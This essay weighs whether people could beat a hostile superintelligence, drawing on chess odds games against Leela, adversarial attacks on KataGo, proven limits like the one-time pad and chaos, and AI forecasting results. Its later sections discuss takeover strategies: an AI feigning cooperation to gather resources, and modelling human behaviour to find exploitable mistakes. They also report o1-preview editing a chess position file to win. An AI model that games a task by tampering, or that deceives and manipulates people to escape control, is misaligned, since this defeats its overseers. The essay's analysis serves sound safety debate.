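People facing a hostile superintelligence would have to beat it, or at least hold it off, without seeing its plans. The argument that they would fail has four steps:

1. The more skilful side usually wins a contest, and the bigger the difference in skill, the more reliably it wins.
2. A conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would be a contest.
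3. The superintelligence would be much more skilful than people at everything that mattered in it.
4. The superintelligence would therefore almost certainly win.

You can accept that a superintelligence would beat humanity without knowing how it would win. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. According to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a LessWrong essay by the blogger titotal, Miles sees no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

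Most of the evidence for step 1 comes from games in which both sides start with equal forces, but an amateur with a king and queen can beat any grandmaster with only a king. The argument must therefore also assume either that the superintelligence would have enough resources when the conflict began or that its skill would make up for whatever it lacked.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish ships

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to Aztecs seeing a Spanish ship for the first time. The Aztecs can tell the ship is much bigger than a canoe, but nothing in their experience would lead them to expect guns.

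The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs illustrates well how people can lose to something they could not have imagined. It is weaker evidence about the effect of intelligence, because the Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs. They had inherited steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships from centuries of invention across Europe and Asia.

Better technology was not enough by itself either. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. By the summer of 1520 the Spaniards had been in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, for more than seven months, and the Aztecs knew what guns could do. They drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés took the city a year later, after a siege of nearly three months. By then smallpox had killed a large share of its people, including an emperor, and he had tens of thousands of allied warriors from Tlaxcala and other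 states hostile to the Aztecs.

Nobody can say exactly how much smallpox and local allies each contributed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. The epidemic had nothing to do with Spanish skill. Winning allies took some skill, but the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight. About 500 years earlier, Norse settlers with iron weapons had reached North America without an epidemic or local allies to help them. According to the Icelandic sagas, they left because the local people were hostile and far more numerous.

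Defenders of the argument can reply that a superintelligence would be good at inventing weapons and recruiting allies, so its intelligence would give it the advantages that Cortés owed to history and luck. That may be so, but the superintelligence would still need time and materials, and the analogy doesn't show whether it would get them. The Aztecs also could not control what the Spaniards brought, whereas the people who build a superintelligence decide what it has at the start.

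### What a difference in rating predicts

Skill is easier to measure in chess than in war, because people have played millions of games under the same rules. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If your opponent's rating is d points higher than yours, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If your ratings are equal, d is 0 and you can expect ½. If your opponent is 400 points ahead, you can expect 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 800 points it is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 1 percent. Each further 400 points divides your expected score by roughly ten.

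Upsets do happen at gaps like these. *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (Ris 2026) presents a game won by a player rated almost 600 points below the opponent, a gap at which the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 3 percent. In another episode of the same series, *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (Ris 2026), a young Thai player rated 1858 defeats Andrey Esipenko, a grandmaster from the elite group rated around 2700. These games are consistent with the formula, because Ris picks out surprising results from an enormous number of ordinary ones.

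Ratings can also lag behind a player's real strength, especially if the player is young. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the 17-year-old Roman Dehtiarov entered the 2026 European Championship with a rating of 2452 and won it with results typical of a player rated 2781.

The Elo formula is much less reliable for gaps of thousands of points. Titotal's rating is about 1100 and Stockfish 14's is an estimated 3549, so the formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning. Nobody can check that figure, because someone who played ten games a day would wait about 350 years for a win. Titotal suspects that the real chance is even lower, perhaps about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. In Blass's chess forum thread on such mismatches, *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, one commenter applied the formula to a gap of only 600 points but doubted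 the result, because the Elo system wasn't designed for such large differences.

The formula also assumes that one number can represent each player's strength. Suppose Ann is a ten-to-one favourite against Bob, and Bob is a ten-to-one favourite against Carl. The formula then makes Ann a hundred-to-one favourite against Carl, even if they have never met. This will be wrong if Carl knows a trick that works only on Ann. The problem is worse outside games, because people and superintelligences have no record of past contests from which to calculate a rating.

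### What an extra queen is worth

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a handicap, such as a missing piece. These games roughly measure how much material can offset a difference in skill.

Titotal played a series of odds games against the chess engine Stockfish at full strength. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal took about 30 more games to win.

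To win, titotal avoided blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, titotal started the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, titotal had 27 points against 18, an advantage of 50 percent. The exchanges also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook was less useful because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late, so titotal had to survive the opening with effectively equal forces.

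The Elo formula predicts that a player rated about 3900 would score 90 percent against an opponent rated 3549. The queen was therefore worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal, who concludes that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

Commenters on the essay objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent, and they turned out to be right. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the other player will find the best reply, so it avoids risky traps that a perfect opponent would see through. This makes it too cautious when it is far behind against people, who miss a lot. One commenter pointed out that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura once reached a rating of 2500 on chess.com while deliberately giving away his queen early in every game.

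### Programs trained to give odds

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is another chess program far stronger than any human. Volunteers have trained versions of it for odds games, as Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and others on the project explain. In hundreds of thousands of practice games, Leela always starts with a piece missing and plays against a network that imitates human players, so it learns which good replies people tend to overlook. When choosing a move, it also calculates as if its opponent will remain as fallible as that network.

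The results below are for the human side. The time column gives the minutes each player had for the whole game, then the seconds added after each move.

| Human side | Date | Leela's handicap | Time | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5 of 8 (56%) |
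| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5 of 9 (6%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5 of 14 (32%) |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Jaan Ehlvest | July 2025 | Queen | 3+0 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 20 of 34 (59%) |

*GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) reports that Navara, a Czech grandmaster, prepared for his match against Leela by playing through more than 250 of its games by hand and setting himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep positions simple, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. He won so easily at first that he cut his own thinking time to make the match more even. Both his losses came after that, one of them because he ran out of time. But he was playing the ordinary version of Leela,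 with a setting that made it steer towards complicated positions against weaker players, rather than a version specially trained for odds games.

The trained versions were much harder to beat. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the unofficial match with Lenderman, in which the program won 14 games, lost two and drew two. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won three games and lost ten in its three matches with grandmasters at the same handicap.

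In fast games, even the world's best chess players now struggle against the engine Leela when they start with an extra knight. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won his first game and then lost 13 of the other 15. Other top-50 players had done worse, scoring 4 percent in 80 games without a win. Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook, but he won only two games, drew five and lost seven (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). With an extra queen, he drew a match in which each player had even less time.

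An extra queen does not guarantee victory either. Restrepo (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, quotes Kaufman's account of four games between Ehlvest, once the fifth-best player in the world, and LeelaqueenOdds, a chess engine that starts without its queen. Ehlvest, then 63, lost three of them. He thought he had moved too quickly.

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters, the next title down, failed before Xiong won the prize. Xiong had lost more games than he won on his first day. A second challenge, in which Leela plays without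 either knight, opened on 21 March, and Kaufman expected it would take another player of about Xiong's strength to win it.

### Time to think

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, doubts that three-minute games prove anything, because people make silly mistakes when they are short of time. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington 2026) he asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman partly agrees, and expects the program's rating to be several hundred points lower in slow games. But he says that titled players are reluctant to play slow games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

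Benjamin's match was one of the few slow ones. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024), while Leela moved within a second or two. Blass (2025), later in the same thread, quotes the result as two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. The next day Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored half a point in nine fast games at the same handicap. Benjamin ranks far below Caruana, so the extra time must have made a large difference.

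The largest slow event was in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. The players ranged from strong amateurs to international masters and had 90 minutes each. Leela played up to 12 games at once, at the speed it uses in fast games. Its results were typical of a player rated 2321. The same version's results against top-50 grandmasters in three-minute games were typical of a player rated 2909, so slow play seems to have lowered its performance rating by about 600 points. But the two groups of opponents were very different, and most of the Jerusalem players were aged 12 to 23, so some were probably better than their ratings.

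People also had to play very accurately to keep their advantage in the Jerusalem games. The website Lichess rates accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's choices. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The winners usually simplified the position, as titotal and Navara had done.

Kaufman estimates that at this slow speed, a player rated about 2400 should break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. If Leela without a handicap is about as strong as Stockfish 14, the 2600 player would normally be about 950 points weaker and could expect to score 0.4 percent, which the extra knight raises to 50 percent. The comparison is rough because programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions, but it shows that a modest advantage can offset a very large difference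 in skill if the weaker player has time and knows how to use the advantage. Titotal, who got little use from an extra rook, quotes Kaufman as saying that a handicap helps good players more than bad ones.

### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

A weaker player can sometimes win without a head start. One commenter on titotal's essay says that KataGo, the superhuman Go program Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves, can give the world's best players three or four extra stones at the start and still have an even game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that beats KataGo more than 97 percent of the time but loses to amateurs.

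Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program, the adversary, only on games against copies of KataGo that did not themselves learn. The adversary planned its moves by using KataGo's network to work out what KataGo would do in any position. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough.

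The first adversary exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. It left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, which kept that territory from counting, and KataGo passed without removing them. This worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which exploited a different weakness. This adversary let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late.

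KataGo loses less often to the second adversary when it searches longer, but it still loses most games. The adversary won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million steps per move, the adversary won 72 percent. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can represent this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the next, all the way round. Wang and colleagues expected such circles to be rare among very strong players, because earlier research suggested they become less common as skill increases.

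People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and in 2023 won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs it had never trained against.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was a KataGo network that had practised on hand-built examples of the ring trick, the second was a program trained repeatedly against new adversaries, and the third was a program with a different kind of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but new adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the trick. So a weakness can be hard to remove even after it has been found.

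This is the clearest evidence that a system can be superhuman and still have a weakness simple enough for people to exploit. But people found the weakness with a computer search, not by playing against KataGo themselves. The search could query an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as necessary and lose any number of practice games. A superintelligence might not allow anyone to examine it like that. It might also change its approach after the first defeat, whereas KataGo can only play Go and can't work out why it keeps losing in the same way.

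### From games to a real conflict

The handicap in an odds game is set before play begins, but in a real conflict the side that moves first can often choose when to start. Titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and all the world's armies oppose it, and argues that it would struggle to outthink a missile heading for its computers. Commenters replied that an intelligent system in that position would avoid a fight, cooperate, and gain resources and allies until it was sure to win. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects humanity to start with a large advantage. But the system can gain resources this way only if people hand them over, so how much it has when a conflict starts depends partly on what people decide beforehand.

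Resources are also less secure outside chess. Soldiers, companies and governments can change sides, unlike chess pieces, and humanity is not a single player. Titotal accepts that secret information, betrayal and new inventions all favour the more intelligent side. But humans can also do things that the rules of chess forbid. A player may not unplug Leela during a game, whereas the owners of a computer centre can cut off its power.

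People might also have AI systems on their side. An amateur who copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control, with far more resources, might defeat a more intelligent one. The Go results support this to some extent, since Wang and colleagues' program found a trick that human players had missed. But the same trick worked on several programs, so AI systems built in similar ways could all fail together. People would also need to know that the AI systems helping them were on their side.

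A weaker side is more likely to win at least once if it can make many attempts. Someone with a 1 percent chance of winning each game has a 63 percent chance of winning at least once in 100 games, if the games are independent. Players who learn from their defeats, as Xiong did, have an even better chance. Blass predicts that if a program ever breaks even with top players in slow odds games, the players will learn from the experience and win the rematch. People could not count on a rematch with a superintelligence if the first defeat were permanent. They could get some practice against weaker AI systems, but those systems might have different weaknesses from a superintelligence.

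A weaker side's chances also depend on whether the stronger side has to wait for it. Leela can't move until its opponent has moved, which is why having 90 minutes helped its opponent so much in Jerusalem. In a war, a system could act many times while people are still discussing what to do, if it thinks a thousand times faster than they do. The results of the three-minute games may then be a better guide than those of the 90-minute games, except where progress depends on something slow, such as building a factory.

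A superintelligence could also use Wang and colleagues' method on us. It could build a model of how people behave, search for situations where they make bad mistakes, and test its ideas on the model before trying them on real people. Leela's odds versions already do this on a small scale by practising against an imitation of human players. The method worked in Go because KataGo stayed the same while the adversary improved, and human habits also change slowly. People can partly protect themselves with institutions that don't depend on any one person's judgement, such as those that require several officials to approve a payment, but they would have to set these up before they knew which mistakes to guard against.

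The outcome also depends on what counts as success. In Jerusalem, people won only five of their 31 games against Leela, but they drew another eight. Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is still far behind. If people only need to keep what they already have, a draw may be enough. But a draw ends a chess game, whereas people would have to keep holding off a superintelligence for as long as it remained hostile.

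## What greater intelligence cannot achieve

A person can always force at least a draw at noughts and crosses, however intelligent the opponent is. Mathematicians have proved some other limits on what a superintelligence could achieve. But many supposed limits are only problems that nobody has solved yet, and a superintelligence might solve them.

### Solved games and a perfect cipher

Solving a game means working out the result of perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved draughts, after running computers on the problem for much of the previous 18 years. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but they did not have to examine them all, since one good reply to each of the opponent's moves is enough to secure a draw. Their program, Chinook, can now draw against any opponent, including a superintelligence. A superintelligence would probably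 still beat a person who played without Chinook's help.

The one-time pad, a cipher, has a similar guarantee. Suppose a general wants to send an army a single digit, 1 for attack or 0 for retreat. Beforehand, the general and the army share the result of a secret coin toss. The general sends the true digit if the toss was tails and the other digit if it was heads. An enemy who intercepts a 1 knows that it means attack if the toss was tails and retreat if it was heads. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the enemy has learned nothing about the order.

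A longer message needs one toss for each binary digit. Let m be the message, k the list of tosses (the key) and c what the enemy sees, so that

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ means flipping each digit of m wherever k has a 1. For any other message m′ of the same length, exactly one key, c ⊕ m′, would have produced the same c. All keys are equally likely, so P(m | c) = P(m), meaning that each message is exactly as probable after the interception as before. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. It holds against any mind and any computer.

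The proof assumes that the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never used twice. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some keys twice, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. The cipher also doesn't prevent tampering. An enemy who flips the general's digit in transit changes an order to attack into an order to retreat, or the reverse, without knowing which order the general gave.

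Intelligence cannot replace missing information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, so nobody can reliably find one of two million equally likely numbers by asking 20 questions. A clever questioner can do better only if some numbers are more likely than others, for example because people have favourites.

### The laws of physics

Physical laws are less certain than theorems, because people learn them from observation, but some have survived a great many tests. For example, no signal travels faster than light. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so however fast a system on Earth thought, it would need at least six minutes to detect an event on Mars and get a response back there. It could avoid this delay by sending a copy of itself to Mars in advance.

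Many physical limits are so high that they give people little protection, and others rule out less than they appear to. Some ciphers, for example, use 256-bit keys. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing a bit, so an ordinary computer that erased one bit for every key it tried would need about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules to try them all, even at three degrees above absolute zero. That is as much energy as nearly 30 billion Sun-like stars give off in their lifetimes. But this only rules out trying every key on that sort of computer. A quantum computer could do the search in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, and a mathematician might find a shortcut that takes far fewer.

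Experiments also take time. If a drug causes harm only after ten years, a trial that looks for the harm directly has to last ten years. A good enough theory of the human body could make the trial unnecessary, but building and checking that theory would require a lot of data.

Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome of a real-world decision, because too many variables affect one another. But people face the same limit and still make decisions, so a superintelligence would only have to choose better than they do to outmanoeuvre them.

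### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask what would still limit a mind that had unlimited memory and computing power but had to obey the laws of physics. They focus on prediction, where such a mind ought to have an unusually large advantage. Their main example of a limit is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

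Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error e₀ then grows to e₀ × 2^(t/2) after t days. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, it lasts for

t = 2 log₂(E / e₀) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the weather 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors about small gusts grow much faster than errors about large storms. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, the historical average for a place is a better guide than present simulations.

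Heninger (2023) gives an example from pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Knowing the ball's starting position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by about four bounces.

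People can still predict a good deal about chaotic systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer on average than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting such averages, and might find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably.

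The human brain may be partly chaotic too. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), neurons can behave chaotically, and uncertainty about their behaviour typically grows large in less than a second. Where a person's behaviour depends on such neurons, even the most accurate copy of the brain that physics allows would soon behave differently from the original. In that case, a superintelligence could not find the perfect thing to say by testing thousands of sentences on a copy of its victim's brain.

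This would rule out only one way to manipulate people. Swindlers manage without copies of their victims' brains by relying on habits that many people share, such as trusting a caller who claims to be from the bank. AI Impacts agrees that some human behaviour is predictable.

### Steering what one cannot forecast

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that chaotic systems can be controlled without forecasting their every move. Similarly, a driver crossing a windy bridge cannot forecast the gusts, but can stay in lane by turning the wheel a little after each one. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright and make it predictable.

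The calculation about the weather shows why steering is so much easier. If errors double every two days, they grow by a factor of about 1.41 (√2) each day. Suppose an agent corrects the system once a day, each time bringing it within a distance δ of where the agent wants it. The system will then never be more than about 1.41δ away. Without further corrections, it would be about 33,000δ away after 30 days.

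The agent needs regular measurements, enough power to make the corrections and continued access to the system. People can deny it some of these. They can also make their own corrections, and the system may then end up in a state that neither they nor the agent intended.

Chaos therefore rules out some imagined plans but not others. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that subtly changes how its listener speaks to the next person, starting a long chain of events that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. No mind could calculate such a chain in advance. But an AI with access to the internet could watch each stage and adjust its plan when something unexpected happened, as human conspirators do.

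*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that if the unpredictability of the world made planning impossible, people could not plan either. People manage to plan by finding the parts of the world that are regular. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress. Kaj Sotala similarly argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that the existence of limits to prediction does not imply that humans are close to them.

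### Real games have more moves

A limit proved for a simplified model may not hold in the real world. The proof about draughts covers only legal moves, but players can also distract, threaten or bribe each other. Similarly, a spy can photograph a one-time pad instead of trying to break the encryption.

People cannot rule out surprises in a rich domain, such as human psychology. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that nearly every practical problem involves a rich domain, or may for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others. It lists things a chess player could do besides playing well, such as choosing a move likely to fool this particular opponent, annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, moving pieces when nobody is looking and tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

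Computers have already found moves of this sort. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a program that used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio that picked up its signal from nearby computers. In 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to win against a strong chess program. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded the position, giving itself a winning one.

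Arbital recommends assuming that a superintelligence has a substantial chance of finding a strategy nobody foresaw, unless its options are extremely restricted. This is sensible advice for engineers, who can lose a great deal by overlooking such a strategy, but it is not evidence that one always exists. The article notes that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, and that nobody expects an AI to use this. Many of the options it lists require something a particular system may lack, such as money, hands or a way to contact the referee. Engineers can therefore make a domain less rich by removing options, although they may not know about all of them.

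### Barriers that nobody had proved

Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message, such as a software update. HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using it yet, so the discovery did no damage.

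The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, measured in bits. Breaking a scheme with a strength of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, so reducing 128 bits to 64 divides the attacker's work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

Unlike the one-time pad, HAWK had not been proved secure against every attacker. Designers of such schemes typically prove that forging a signature would be at least as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem. They then assume that the problem is hard because good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it. Most of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on such assumptions. Computer scientists had relied on similar assumptions about the speed of algorithms, and in October 2026 an AI-assisted proof disproved one of them, the 3SUM hypothesis.

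People can break such schemes without AI. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE had been open to public scrutiny for about five years. The HAWK case is therefore better evidence that years of expert review can miss a weakness than that AI has a special power to find one. It is also a single case, and failed AI attacks rarely make the news. But anyone who planned to contain a superintelligence with cryptography would be relying on it being unable to solve problems that people haven't solved.

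### Does cleverness matter less in long plans?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept that AI systems may become far better than people at processing information, but doubt that this would help much with long-term plans. The world becomes harder to predict further ahead, so the advantage of a sophisticated forecast over a simple rule of thumb shrinks and eventually disappears.

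Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, whose results people can evaluate directly, from long-term ones, whose results appear only after the plan is complete. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in this sense, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Making a country richer over a generation is a long-term goal. They argue that in a conflict with an AI that had long-term goals, people would have the help of many AI systems with short-term goals. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and expect the first to have little or no advantage.

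Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, where the average is about 5. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. They argue that if the ability these tests measure were the key to leading a company or a country, the leaders would come from the very top of the range.

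In the same figures, among people who do roughly the same job, those with more responsibility had higher scores. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 5.8, those with 25 to 249 employees 6.2, and those with more 6.7. AI Impacts offers another explanation for the difference between professions: leaders may also need charisma, so companies and voters accept somewhat lower scores to get it. All of these groups are between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations above average, so the figures provide little evidence about a mind far beyond the human range.

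Barak and Edelman also think it may be hard to train an AI to make long-term plans. If a system learns only from the final result, and each action has a small chance of leading to a dead end, it will rarely complete a long plan and so will have little to learn from. With a 1 percent chance at each step, 37 percent of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only 0.004 percent do for 1,000. Chess programs can return to an earlier position and try again, which nobody can do in the real world. This is a real obstacle to one method of training, but it matters less for a system that learns from records of people's plans or gets feedback on each stage. It also doesn't limit a superintelligence that already exists.

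Barak and Edelman's main argument shows that chess exaggerates the value of looking far ahead, but an agent can pursue a long-term goal by solving one short-term problem after another and revising its plan as it goes. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software and parts of scientific research, so it would be strongest at these short-term problems. They answer that people would have AI systems to defend them, and could use these to write software with formal proofs of its security. Chaos in the wider world does not settle whether the defence would keep up. As a reader commented below their essay, they would have to rule out every clever long-term strategy, because an AI would need to find only one that works.

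A human with an AI adviser may also eventually stop being useful. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything.

### Forecasting political events

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess is unusual, because there are few real-world tasks in which human limitations matter so much that AI can far outperform people. They believe that in many other tasks some error is unavoidable, and trained people already make close to the minimum. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

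The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows what unavoidable error means. It is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event has a chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first part depends on the forecaster. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 60 percent can expect a score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22, and one who says 70 percent can expect 0.21, so perfect judgement improves the score by only about 5 percent in this case.

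A small improvement in the score can still be valuable. If a bet that pays a dollar trades at 60 cents, someone who knows the true chance is 70 percent can expect to make 10 cents on each bet, a return of about 17 percent. The chance q also depends on what information the forecaster can get. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that an AI system from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He estimates that such a system can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

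In the last two years, AI systems have gone from clearly worse than the best human forecasters to about level with them. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, gave language models 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the average of the human crowd, but were significantly less accurate than superforecasters, people who ranked among the best in earlier tournaments. A few months later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that did about as well as superforecasters on the ForecastBench test.

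That second result came from questions about past events whose outcomes the system was not supposed to know. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a survey by Metaculus, such tests are prone to leaks, because a search for old news can turn up an article written after the event. The developers of AIA Forecaster found leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. Tests on events that have not yet happened avoid this problem.

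Metaculus runs tests of this kind, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. A score of 0 means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these figures:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95 percent confidence interval |
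|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval, calculated from the published p-value of 0.935, means that the bots could really have been about six points better or worse than the professionals, so the summer result is a tie. Individual professionals still did well, taking the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranked people and bots together, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Choosing good bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

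The other important test is ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting websites.

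Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison with later systems relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants could see the current market price. By August, none of the 527 had demonstrably beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that copied the price would therefore have looked about as good as either of them.

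Some people make much stronger claims about AI forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a company founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences.

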